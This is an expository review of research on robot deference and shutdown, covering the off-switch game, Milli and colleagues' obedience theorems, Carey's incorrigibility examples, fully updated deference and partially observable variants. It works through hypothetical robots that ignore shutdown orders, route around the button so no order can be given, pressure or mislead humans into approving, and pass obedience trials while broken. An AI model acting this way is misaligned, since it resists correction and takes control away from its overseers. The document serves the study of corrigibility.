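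To see how much the robot's margin of error matters, the paper simulates 1,000 humans with randomly generated tastes, each of whom gives the robot 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Three other robots tracked their uncertainty, using methods of differing accuracy, and all three deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions. Even a rough estimate of uncertainty was much better than none. The simulated humans' errors followed exactly the rule that the robots assumed, so the simulation does not test how the robots would cope with people who err in other ways.

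Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend their signalling game to a human who cannot rank two options because each is better in a different respect. If the robot forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other next week. The robot will conclude from these reversals that she is prone to error, though she may not have made a mistake, and it will have less reason to defer to her. They point out that companies usually collect the preferences used to train language models through forced choices of this kind, by asking people to pick the better of two answers. They propose letting people say that they cannot choose.

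### A robot that can refuse an order

In the models so far, the robot cannot hear the human's answer and then ignore it. Neth mainly objected that a robot might prefer to keep that option. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already worked out in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) what a robot with that option would do over many rounds.

Milli and colleagues call their model a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything relevant. At each step the human orders the robot to take a particular action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both receive the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, which for a car might be speed, comfort and distance from other vehicles. The human knows the weights, and the robot can learn about them only from her orders. She is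 noisily rational, meaning that she usually orders actions that are good for her but sometimes makes mistakes. To simplify the analysis, they mostly treat each step as a separate choice that has no effect on later steps.

They compare a blindly obedient robot, which carries out every order, with a robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what she does. The second robot estimates the weights from all her orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate, whether or not she has just ordered it.

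Two measures describe the result. Obedience here is the probability that the robot follows an order of any kind, not only an order to shut down. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns on average than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

By Theorem 1, the best possible robot uses the average of the weights over its current beliefs, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. The reward is a weighted sum, so an action's expected reward depends only on the average weights, and the robot can take the action with the highest expected reward. Following the order is one of its options, so by its own beliefs it cannot do worse than by obeying.

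Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that if the robot's estimate of the weights converges on the truth, its advantage converges on the largest possible value, which is the gap between the reward from perfect orders and the reward from the human's actual orders. Its obedience converges on the probability that her order is the best one available. A robot that has learned what she wants therefore obeys her only when she is right, and it gains most from its autonomy when she is most prone to error.

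By Theorem 3, the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, any weights consistent with her orders so far make her latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey. Conversely, if the best robot always obeys, it gains no advantage over following orders. Theorem 2 implies that its advantage must approach the largest possible value, so that value must be zero, which is true only if her orders leave nothing to improve and she is therefore rational.

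Milli and colleagues simulated the process with 10 possible actions in each round, 10 features and β = 2. They drew the human's weights at random for each run and the actions' features at random for each round. The learning robot's autonomy advantage rose to its maximum as its obedience fell, until it obeyed her only when she ordered the best action. With these settings, the human picks the best of the ten actions roughly half the time, so a robot that knows her preferences overrules her in about half the rounds. When they made the human noisier, the eventual advantage was larger, but the robot took longer to reach it because noisier orders are weaker evidence about what she wants.

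These results are not a reason to welcome disobedience in general, because Theorem 1 assumes that the robot has correct prior beliefs and a correct model of the human's errors, and that an order to stop counts the same as any other order. Milli and colleagues think that in the long term robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make sure robots err on the side of obedience.

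### Which learners err on the side of obedience

One option is to choose a suitable method for estimating the human's preferences. The best robot combines her orders with a prior belief about those preferences. A maximum-likelihood robot has no prior and adopts the preference weights that make her actual orders most probable.

Theorem 4 concerns the first order the robot receives. Call an order dominated if no possible weights would make it the best action. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the human cares about, the middle action is never better than both of the others. If a maximum-likelihood robot caps the size of its weights at a large enough value, it obeys the first order exactly when the order is not dominated. (Without a cap the estimate does not exist, because after a single order larger weights always fit slightly better.) No robot that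 acts on an estimate of the weights can follow a dominated order, so none is more obedient to the first order than the maximum-likelihood robot. A robot with a prior may refuse even a first order that is not dominated, if its prior strongly favors weights that make another action better.

Theorem 5 covers a robot that misjudges how noisy the human is. The mistake doesn't change the actions of a maximum-likelihood robot. The probability of her orders depends only on the weights divided by β, so a robot that assumes β is twice its true value estimates weights that are twice as large. This doubles the value of every action and leaves their ranking unchanged. The best robot is less robust, because β determines how much her orders count against its prior. If it overestimates her noise, it relies on its prior for too long.

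A robot's error about what the human values does more damage. Milli and colleagues gave some robots models with too few features and others models with too many. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right model, and their autonomy advantage still rose to the maximum. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and their advantage could be negative, which Milli and colleagues call "rebellion regret". In those cases, the human would have done better with a blindly obedient robot.

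The difference arises partly because many sensible orders look dominated, like the middle action in the example, when the robot sees only two of the ten features. The robot then concludes that the human made a mistake. With more features, it can find preferences that would explain almost any order. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

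A robot can also test whether its model is missing features. Milli and colleagues have it obey every one of the first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. If the model has the right features, such a robot should follow nearly all the orders. If the share it would have followed is clearly below 100%, the robot being tested concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

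The trial period is a special case of what Milli and colleagues call policy mixing. In each round the robot either obeys blindly or acts on its own estimate, and the probability that it obeys blindly shrinks towards zero over time. This makes the robot more obedient early on without reducing its eventual advantage. Because the extra obedience is temporary, it protects the human only if the robot's model is good by the time that obedience ends. Ryan Carey's objection to policy mixing as a remedy for a wrong model is discussed in the next section.

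### If the robot can cause or cure the mistakes

In all of these models, the robot reasons about how often the human errs but cannot influence how often she does. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) calls a robot's policy influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original policy did and the human responds by behaving differently. For example, an autonomous car might merge into an aggressive driver's lane so that she switches to driving defensively. The definition covers both explanations that help humans decide and pressure that overrides their judgement.

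Asking the human to confirm an order is one of the simplest ways to reduce her mistakes. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the robot aims to preserve people's power to achieve their goals, and it sometimes asks for confirmation because this lowers their error rate. In a minimal model with an error rate of 10%, the robot asks twice before it obeys. If the human's slips are independent, a mistaken order gets through only when she slips three times in a row, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Repetition would not help if she had misunderstood the situation, since she would give the same wrong answer each time. The robot in a follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), also avoids overwhelming people with too many options.

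The formula in Theorem 2 of the original paper still gives Δ for any particular decision rule, but the robot now has several rules to choose from. Reducing the human's noise raises the incentive to defer. In the earlier table, cutting β from 20 to 5 raises Δ from 0.22 to 2.11 for the very uncertain robot. For the fairly confident robot, Δ rises only from −0.94 to −0.76, so that robot would have to remove nearly all her mistakes before it was willing to wait.

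Pressure can also make the robot willing to wait. If μ is positive and pressure produces a yes with probability λ, as in the previous section, both terms of the formula are multiplied by 1 − λ. For the toddler's car, Δ rises from about −3.7 towards zero as λ approaches 1. The car could then show the child the red switch, provided it also kept the child from pressing it.

In the model of Wängberg and colleagues, influence lets the robot choose two of the five statistics, the human's two error rates. The robot gains from lowering either rate, but not equally. If it is 90% sure that a plan is worth +10 rather than −10, a one-percentage-point drop in the share of good plans the human blocks is worth 0.09 to it, while a one-point rise in the share of bad plans she catches is worth 0.01. The robot would therefore accept any influence that reduces the share of bad plans she catches by less than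 nine points for each extra point of good plans she allows. A more confident robot would accept an even larger reduction.

The signalling game's conclusion that uncertainty is necessary for deference no longer holds if the robot can make sure that the human says yes. A robot that can do this, and is certain a plan is good, gets the same value from waiting for her permission as from acting at once, so an observer who saw it wait could not infer that it had any doubts.

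A robot that chooses what to propose can have some of this power without changing her decision rule. Benavoli and colleagues compare several ways of choosing. A "collaborative" robot picks the proposal with the highest expected value after allowing for her mistakes, while a "corporate" robot picks the one she is most likely to accept. If she is rational and the robot knows her preferences, the collaborative robot proposes the best option, but the corporate robot may propose anything better than what she has now.

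Emmons and colleagues ran a simulation in which the robot could change what the human saw. She had to choose one of five products, each with two attributes. She could see one attribute of every product, while the robot could see the other attribute of two of them. The robot could also hide products' attributes from her, which stopped her from choosing those products. When her choices were close to random, the robot did best by hiding as many as it could, in effect choosing for her, even though it had less information than she did. As she became more rational, hiding attributes did more harm because it kept her from using what she knew.

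Theorem 1 of Milli and colleagues still holds within a single round even if the robot can influence the human's orders. Once she has given an order, the best robot can do at least as well as it would by obeying, provided that it correctly models how its own behaviour affected the order. If it overlooks its influence, it will mistake the results of its own pressure for her preferences. Theorem 5 may fail, because its argument requires β to be the same in every round. If the robot's behaviour makes her careful in some rounds and careless in others, rescaling the weights no longer cancels the error.

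Only one direction of Theorem 3 still holds. A robot has no reason to disobey a human whose orders are always the best available. But a robot that can get the human to order whatever it thinks best will also obey every order, however poor her judgement, so perfect obedience no longer shows that she is rational.

The ten-order trial has a similar weakness, because it counts how many of her orders the robot's model can explain. If the robot offers her a menu of orders and leaves out every action that is dominated under its model, by Theorem 4 it would have followed any order she picks from the menu. It passes the trial with a perfect score, whatever features its model is missing, and starts to overrule her.

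## A robot with a wrong model ignores or avoids the command

A robot that overrules people when it thinks they are mistaken needs a good model of what they want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when the model is wrong and the robot cannot discover the error. His games start from the supervision model of Milli and colleagues, in which the robot can refuse the human's orders. In Carey's version, the robot's reward function may contain a programming error that the robot never suspects, and the human can order the robot to shut down in "button states".

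### A sign error in the reward function

The human's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. She knows its value, but the robot does not. The robot chooses between a safe action, which is worth 1 to her, and a risky action, which is worth 2 − 52θ. The robot has this formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% the programmers have made a sign error and it has 2 + 52θ instead.

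| Outcome | True value to the human | Value according to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Risky action, θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It is otherwise well designed. It has the right probabilities for θ, and it assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks an order at random. It is uncertain about the value of the risky action, but this gives it no reason to defer, because its formula rules out any chance that the action is bad. Learning more about θ would not help. If the robot found out that θ was 1, its estimate of the action's value would rise from an average of 28 to 54, although the true value would be −50.

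For each game, Carey asks whether the human can get a positive expected reward. The simplest game has no shutdown button. The fault and θ = 1 coincide in 10% × 50% = 5% of cases, and the robot then takes the risky action whatever she orders. She loses 50 in these cases, which contributes −2.5 to her expected reward. The other 95% of cases cannot make up for this, because she never gets more than 2 in any of them. Her expected reward is −1.05 even if she always gives the best order.

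That total depends on the figures Carey chose. If programmers made the error in 5% of cases, the human could expect to gain about 0.2, and she would break even at an error rate just under 6%. But a robot with the fault behaves the same way however rare the fault is.

### From ignoring the button to avoiding it

Carey then adds a button state between the robot's choice of the risky action and the harm. The human can now see that the robot has chosen wrongly and order it to shut down, which would give her 0 instead of −50. The faulty robot ignores the order because its formula values carrying on at 2 or 54 and shutting down at 0. Since a shutdown order can never be the best one under that formula, the robot can explain it only as one of her rare random mistakes. The button therefore leaves her result at −2.5.

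In the next game, the programmers hard-code the response to the button. The robot always shuts down when ordered to, and makes all its other decisions as before. The human can now order the safe action at the start, and order a shutdown if the robot reaches the button state anyway. A working robot takes the safe action and she gets 1. A faulty robot takes the risky action, reaches the button state and shuts down, so she gets 0. Her expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. (She could raise this to 1.45 by ordering the risky action whenever θ is 0, but Carey needs only one way of playing that comes out positive.)

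Carey's last change adds a route around the button state, where the human can order a shutdown. The robot still obeys every shutdown order, and it knows that it will. The faulty robot thinks the human has no good reason to order a shutdown, but it allows for a small chance that she will do so by mistake. Since it cannot disobey, it can only be sure of avoiding shutdown by staying out of the button state, so it takes the detour. This brings back the loss of 50, and the human again has no strategy with a positive expected reward.

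The robot values the risky action at 28 on average and thinks the human errs less than 1% of the time, so it expects to lose less than 0.3 by passing through the button state. Even this small expected loss is enough to make it avoid that state if the detour doesn't reduce its reward.

The robot that takes the detour would obey any shutdown command but makes sure the human cannot give one, whereas the robot that ignored the button disobeyed a command she had given.

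The robot has not changed the human's decision rule either. She would have stopped the plan if she had had the chance, and the robot has influenced only whether she gets that chance. In the off-switch game, this would count as acting at once. The robot can still take that option by going somewhere else, even if designers protect the switch and make the robot obey it.

### Paying the robot to shut down

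Engineers might try to remove the robot's reason for taking the detour by changing its rewards, most simply by adding a large fixed reward for shutting down. By the faulty robot's formula, going ahead is worth 28 on average, so the reward must be about that large before the robot stops avoiding the button state. But a working robot can earn at most 2 by doing its job, so it will also go to the button state, shut itself down and collect the reward. The human avoids the disaster but always gets 0, because a shutdown is worth nothing to her. Soares and colleagues had found that a fixed reward can be too low or too high, and here any reward high enough for the faulty robot is far too high for the working one.

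The other patch uses utility indifference, a principle Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, under which a robot that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Carey tests what he calls a very naive version, which calculates this reward once the robot has reached the button state. The robot then has nothing to gain by resisting, but it decides earlier whether to go to that state. The reward makes going there and avoiding it equally good, apart from any gain or loss from the detour itself.

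If the detour carries a small penalty, the robot goes through the button state and the human can again secure 0.9. If it brings a small benefit, the robot takes it and she again cannot secure a gain. Carey thinks a benefit is just as realistic as a penalty, because the robot might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power. Whether the patch prevents a loss of 50 therefore depends on the sign of a trivial quantity. The same reasoning applies to a robot that can remove the parts of itself that respond to shutdown orders, or build other agents without them.

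Engineers could instead set the reward for shutting down equal to what the robot would get by avoiding shutdown. The robot would then be indifferent between the two, so its preferences would often not determine what it did. Engineers could tell it to break ties by deferring to the human. But it would face a tie whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, and if it deferred every time, giving it autonomy would have little point. Carey leaves the problem unsolved. A later section covers more formal versions of the indifference method.

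### A trial that a broken robot passes

If the programmers could detect a wrong model early, they would not need to rely on the button. Carey doubts that Milli and colleagues' trial period would be enough, because it detects only some kinds of error. In his counterexample, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one at each step, and the situation then resets. The robot's model treats the two as a single action, and when the robot acts on its own, it always performs the worse one.

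During the trial, the human keeps ordering the better action and the robot carries it out. The robot's model predicts that she will order the same action every time, and she does, so the robot passes with a perfect score. From then on it performs the worse action at every step. If the better action is to shut down, the robot can ignore shutdown orders permanently.

If the robot's model is missing features, the human's orders look strange to the robot, so the trial can detect the omission. If the model treats two actions as the same when the human distinguishes them, her orders look more predictable than they are.

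### A small module that works when the rest fails

Carey concludes that designers need a shutdown button for cases where all their other precautions have failed. A robot that relied on uncertainty alone would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning about every possible world and set of preferences is intractable, so programmers will use approximations, any of which may contain a mistake. Errors in the robot's prior beliefs or in how it discounts the future could cause the same kind of trouble as the sign error.

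Carey therefore proposes a separate shutdown module, small and simple enough for programmers to verify its code rigorously. He sets three conditions for the rest of the robot:

- the module can override its actions when a shutdown command arrives;
- it has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- it has some small incentive to keep the module.

These conditions should hold even if the reward function, the prior beliefs or the list of available actions is wrong. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Carey's research, argues that designers need further safeguards even when a robot learns its objective from people.

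Carey accepts that a shutdown button works only if some part of the robot works. In the comments under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online post about the assumptions behind the off-switch result, an adviser to the project points out that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. The argument for the module is that a few lines of code are easier to get right than a complete account of human preferences.

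That argument is convincing for the first condition, which the hard-coded robot already meets, but the other two are much harder to meet. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe a robot that meets all three, but he does not describe one. The indifference patch shows that even a small benefit can give a robot a reason to get rid of its button.

Read literally, the conditions also allow a robot to keep its module working and obey every command it receives, while preventing the human from giving a shutdown command. Carey's robot does this by choosing its route, and another robot might do it by reassuring the human that nothing is wrong. Verification can establish that the module will respond to a command, but it doesn't stop the robot from influencing whether the human gives one.

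### Whether overruling people is a fault

A robot that always obeys the button will also obey it when the human presses it by mistake. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should hand over control when its owner sees that it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a debate about whether a robot's willingness to ignore some shutdown commands is a feature, citing Milli and colleagues, or a bug, citing Carey.

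The two sides' mathematical results are compatible. The proof that a robot loses nothing by using its own judgement assumes that its beliefs are correct, and Carey points out that his faulty robot's beliefs are incorrect and will stay that way. Milli and colleagues think it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences will be wrong in some respects. The remaining question is how much useful disobedience designers should give up to protect people from harmful disobedience.

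In Carey's payoffs, the human loses at most 2 if she mistakenly stops a working robot, and 50 if a faulty robot ignores a justified command. By this rough comparison, unconditional obedience is better for her unless mistaken commands to working robots outnumber justified commands to faulty ones by more than 25 to 1. A toddler who can reach the switch might well exceed that ratio, while a trained operator probably would not. The limit would be lower if stopping were itself dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane.

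The designers have to make this comparison in advance because they cannot leave it to the robot. The faulty robot considers every shutdown command a mistake, so it would always conclude that disobeying is better.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Carey's faulty robot starts with an error that it cannot correct. Researchers at MIRI have raised a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference, which applies to a robot that starts out very uncertain and learns well. A robot that defers because the human knows something it doesn't will have no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from her. If it can foresee this, it may also have a reason to resist being switched off before it has finished learning.

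Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an example. (CHAI is the research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.) A robot thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The robot rules out blue paperclips, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples. If it picks one, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it makes half of each, it is sure to achieve half of what is possible. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, which should also achieve some of the robot's goal.

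Uncertainty is supposed to make a robot defer by making its guesses less likely to succeed. Let h be the share of the robot's aim that people would achieve without it. With two equally likely possibilities left, being switched off is better than guessing if h is more than 0.5. With a million, the robot would prefer to be switched off if h is more than one in a million.

But the robot can also refuse to be switched off, learn what people want, and then act on it. If learning uses up a share c of the total value, this option is worth 1 − c. The robot then prefers to be switched off only if h is greater than 1 − c, however many possibilities it started with. A capable robot that lost little value by learning would expect to do better than people could on their own, so it would stay on.

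The original off-switch game excludes this option, because the robot has no other way to learn. Once a robot has finished learning, it is much like the robot with no uncertainty in Corollary 1, which never has a positive incentive to defer.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that a robot can have a motive to stay on even if its model has no errors and the human is rational. In its example, the game lasts 100 rounds, the robot has two possible plans, and the human can only approve a proposed plan or order a shutdown. The robot proposes one plan, and the human orders a shutdown. The robot correctly infers that this plan is bad. But 99 rounds remain and the other plan may be good, so it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the other plan. If the human can also answer "wait", she can order a shutdown only when neither plan is worth carrying out, and a robot that knows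 this has no reason to stay on after the order. This solution depends on her knowing which other plans the robot might propose and what they are worth.

This robot disobeys the shutdown order but drops the plan that the human rejected. The post suggests that such behaviour, though not strictly corrigible, might still avert the worst outcomes. Carey's faulty robot offers no such protection, because it goes ahead with the plan that the human tried to stop.

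### Russell's replies

If the robot has learned what the human wants, refusing to be switched off may do her no harm, because it will refuse only when staying on is better for her by her own standards. The danger comes from a robot that finishes learning and is still wrong about what she wants. In the paperclip example, the robot can learn people's favourite colour perfectly and still fill the universe with paperclips, because it never considered that they might want something other than office supplies.

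Russell objected that such a robot must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to everything else people might want. With a sensible prior, he argued, it would converge gradually on the truth, and meanwhile it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. In the exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the robot does not have to be certain before it stops deferring. He argued that it stops when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and that any remaining uncertainty then has no effect on its behaviour.

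Russell also applied the off-switch game to a robot that plans only to stay on and keep observing. If this might cause harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot cannot be sure that the human would allow it, so it has a reason to ask her. If the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it. This is a good answer for a robot that takes her refusal as evidence that the plan is bad, but it does not cover a robot whose model implies that a refusal would be a mistake. As Neth's objection showed, such a robot may prefer to hear her answer and keep the option of ignoring it.

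The adviser's comment under *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives an example of such a model. A robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the robot decides that she is too embarrassed to admit she likes vanilla. If it were still uncertain, her request would change its mind, but because it is convinced, it can explain away anything she says.

Russell and Yudkowsky agreed that giving a robot a rule for learning preferences is an advance over giving it a list of them. Russell compared it to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct learning rule is almost certainly simpler than everything the robot would have to learn. But he argued that this does not help with shutdown, because a robot with a perfect rule would not need an off switch and one with a faulty rule would not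 let anyone use the switch or correct the fault.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether a robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's answer was that a small error might not matter much. If the robot's prior excludes the human's exact preferences but includes a version that would give her at least 99.9% of the value, she is probably still far better off than without help. That is true of any error that has only a small effect on her. Carey's sign error changes just one character in the formula, but its effect is large. When θ is 1, it turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

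## A human who knows less than the robot

Carey's faulty robot avoids shutdown because its model is wrong. But a robot with a correct model can also have a reason not to wait for a perfectly rational human to decide, if it knows something she doesn't. This cannot happen in the original off-switch game, because she knows the value of the plan, so nothing the robot knows could improve her decision. A real robot may have read code she hasn't, or have sensors she can't check.

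*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the human knows U. Chance picks a state of the world, which determines U, and each player makes a private observation that depends on the state. The moves and the shared payoff are the same as in the original game. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The goal is to find optimal policy pairs, which are the pairs of human and robot policies with the highest expected payoff. The human's best response when the robot asks depends on which observations lead the robot to ask. Her decision is therefore no longer exogenous, even if the robot is honest and cannot send her messages.

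### The file-deletion game

In the paper's main example, the human wants to delete some files and the robot has code for the job. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

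| The human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code does little harm on the newer one.

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

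The robot does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human follows the same rule as before. Legacy code now runs on both systems and modern code runs only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair. The whole gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have blocked because she couldn't rule out a crash. The one harmful outcome, legacy code running on version 2.0, happens either way.

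A robot that sees legacy code expects a payoff of 1 if it acts at once. If it waits, the human will stop the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting is therefore worth −0.5, and Δ is −1.5. Her rule is the best one available if she doesn't know what the robot has seen, but for legacy code it gives the opposite of the answers she would choose if she knew.

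### Waiting as a signal

If the human knows the robot's policy in the file-deletion game, the robot changes her beliefs just by waiting, because she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Her estimate of the code's value then falls from −1 to −5 on version 1.0 and rises from 2 to 5 on version 2.0.

These new beliefs don't affect her decisions about the files, because she would have stopped the code on version 1.0 and allowed it on version 2.0 anyway. In another example from the paper, new beliefs do change the human's decisions. She sees one number and the robot sees another, and each number is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The plan is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. Whichever number she sees, the plan is worth 0.5 to her on average, so if she ignores the signal she always allows it, and the expected payoff is at most 0.5.

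In one optimal pair, the robot acts at once if it sees a 1 and asks the human first if it sees a 2. A human who sees a 2 can infer from the question, without further evidence, that the numbers match, so she stops the plan. The expected payoff rises to 0.75. The robot's choice of when to ask influences her to say no, and her decision is better as a result.

The signal is useless if the human doesn't interpret it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the stack will probably fall. The human supervising the robot can't see this. Given her priorities, the move is worth −840 on average if the bracket is damaged and +430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so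 she values the move at

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the move go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects it to change nothing, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. She would stop the move if she understood the question as a warning. Otherwise, she would stop it only if she already thought the chance of damage was above about 34%.

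The robot in Tong's example doesn't know the human's priorities, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they are the ones above. Even so, a robot that asks whenever it detects damage, paired with a human who understands why, earns 96 more on average than a robot that never asks. The problem is harder to avoid here than in the off-switch game because the robot can only act or ask, while a robot that could also switch itself off might cancel the move on its own.

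If the game has many rounds, the human can learn from the outcomes she sees and from the robot's questions. But in Tong's model she decides whether she is willing to intervene before she finds out whether the robot has asked, so a question can make her more willing to intervene only from the next round on.

### When one player has nothing to add

Proposition 4.3 in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives a condition under which the robot can safely leave every decision to the human. A player's observations are redundant if they add nothing to what the other player's observations reveal about the state. If the robot's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot always waits, while if the human's are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits.

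To see why the first half holds, suppose the robot sees exactly what the human sees. The human can then make any decision the two could have made together, so they lose nothing if the robot always waits. Making the robot's observation less informative can't raise the best possible payoff. It also doesn't change the payoff from always waiting, which doesn't use the observation, so always waiting is still optimal. The human doesn't need to know the full state, as long as the robot has no useful information to add.

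The original off-switch game illustrates the first half, since the human knows U and the robot has no relevant information of its own. The second half applies to the problem of fully updated deference, where the robot has learned everything the human could tell it.

That robot can stop waiting without lowering the payoff, or it can cancel every plan it expects to be bad and ask about all the others. A rational human who knew it was doing the latter would say yes every time, because she could infer from being asked that the plan was good. The robot would never act without permission, but her decisions would have no effect on what it did.

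Communication can make either player's observations redundant. In the file-deletion game, the robot could tell the human whether the code is legacy or modern, and then always wait. She would allow only compatible code, and the expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than 7/4. If she instead told the robot which version she had, the payoff would also be 2, and the robot would never need to wait. Because the payoffs are equal, they give the players no reason to prefer leaving the final decision to her.

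### How better information can reduce deference

The paper shows that giving either player more information can make the robot wait more or less often, although it never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair. So the robot does not always wait more often when the human learns more or the robot learns less, despite what these results might suggest.

Proposition 4.9 concerns a better-informed human. It uses a variant of the file-deletion game with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

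| The human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of her version number. In the optimal pair, the robot always waits, and she allows the code only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the full number, she can also allow code on version 1.1, where type B is worth running. The robot now waits only with type B and runs type A without asking, which raises the payoff to 4/3. It no longer waits with type A because her new rule would block that type on version 1.0, where it is worth 1, and allow it on version 1.1, where it is worth −2. Waiting would therefore give up the gain on version 1.0 without preventing the loss on version 1.1.

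**A less-informed robot.** In the example for Proposition 4.11, the robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but might add new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. Depending on the number of bugs, the robot's help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert.

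If the robot can tell all three cases apart, it waits when there are few or some bugs and acts at once when there are many. When it waits, novices accept its help and experts refuse it, so the robot helps exactly when its help is worth having, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If the robot can't distinguish some bugs from many, it waits only when there are few and acts at once in the other two cases. It sometimes gives unwanted help to an expert with some bugs, but this lowers the expected payoff less than letting experts refuse help when they have many. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, and the robot waits in one of the three cases instead of two.

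If the robot can report everything it sees, there is an optimal pair in which it always waits. Communication with a smaller vocabulary can instead make the robot wait less (Proposition 5.7 in the full version of the paper, 5.8 in the conference version). In the table below, the robot sees the column, the human sees the row, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| The human sees | The robot sees A | The robot sees B | The robot sees C |
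|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the robot can't send messages, the best it can do is always wait. The human allows the plan only in the bottom row, and the expected payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. If it can send one of two messages, it does best to wait in columns A and B, use the messages to tell her which one it has seen, and act at once in column C. The payoff rises to 39/12 = 3.25. With three messages it can report every column, and it goes back to always waiting for a payoff of about 3.58. (The table changes the third column of the paper's example. With the original numbers, a robot with two messages does equally well by always waiting, so they don't prove the claim.)

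The paper also shows that letting the human say less can make the robot wait less. In that example, the robot waits 40% of the time when the human can send it one of two messages. Without the messages, it waits only 20% of the time and switches itself off otherwise, so it never acts without permission. How often a robot waits therefore doesn't show how often it bypasses the human.

In each example, new information lets the players run the plan in a different set of states. The best set sometimes requires the robot to wait more, and sometimes less.

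### The price of always waiting

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives a reason to worry about a robot even if it acts without asking only when this benefits the human in the model. The payoff may leave out some of her preferences, and a policy that maximises it may then be worse for her than one that waits.

The robot's observations may also be less reliable than it thinks. Suppose that in the file-deletion game it mistakes one type of code for the other with probability e but still follows the same policy. The expected payoff becomes 1.75 − 2e, so always waiting is better only if the robot is wrong more than 37.5% of the time. But if a crash reduced the payoff by 50 instead of 5, always waiting would be better at error rates above about 6%.

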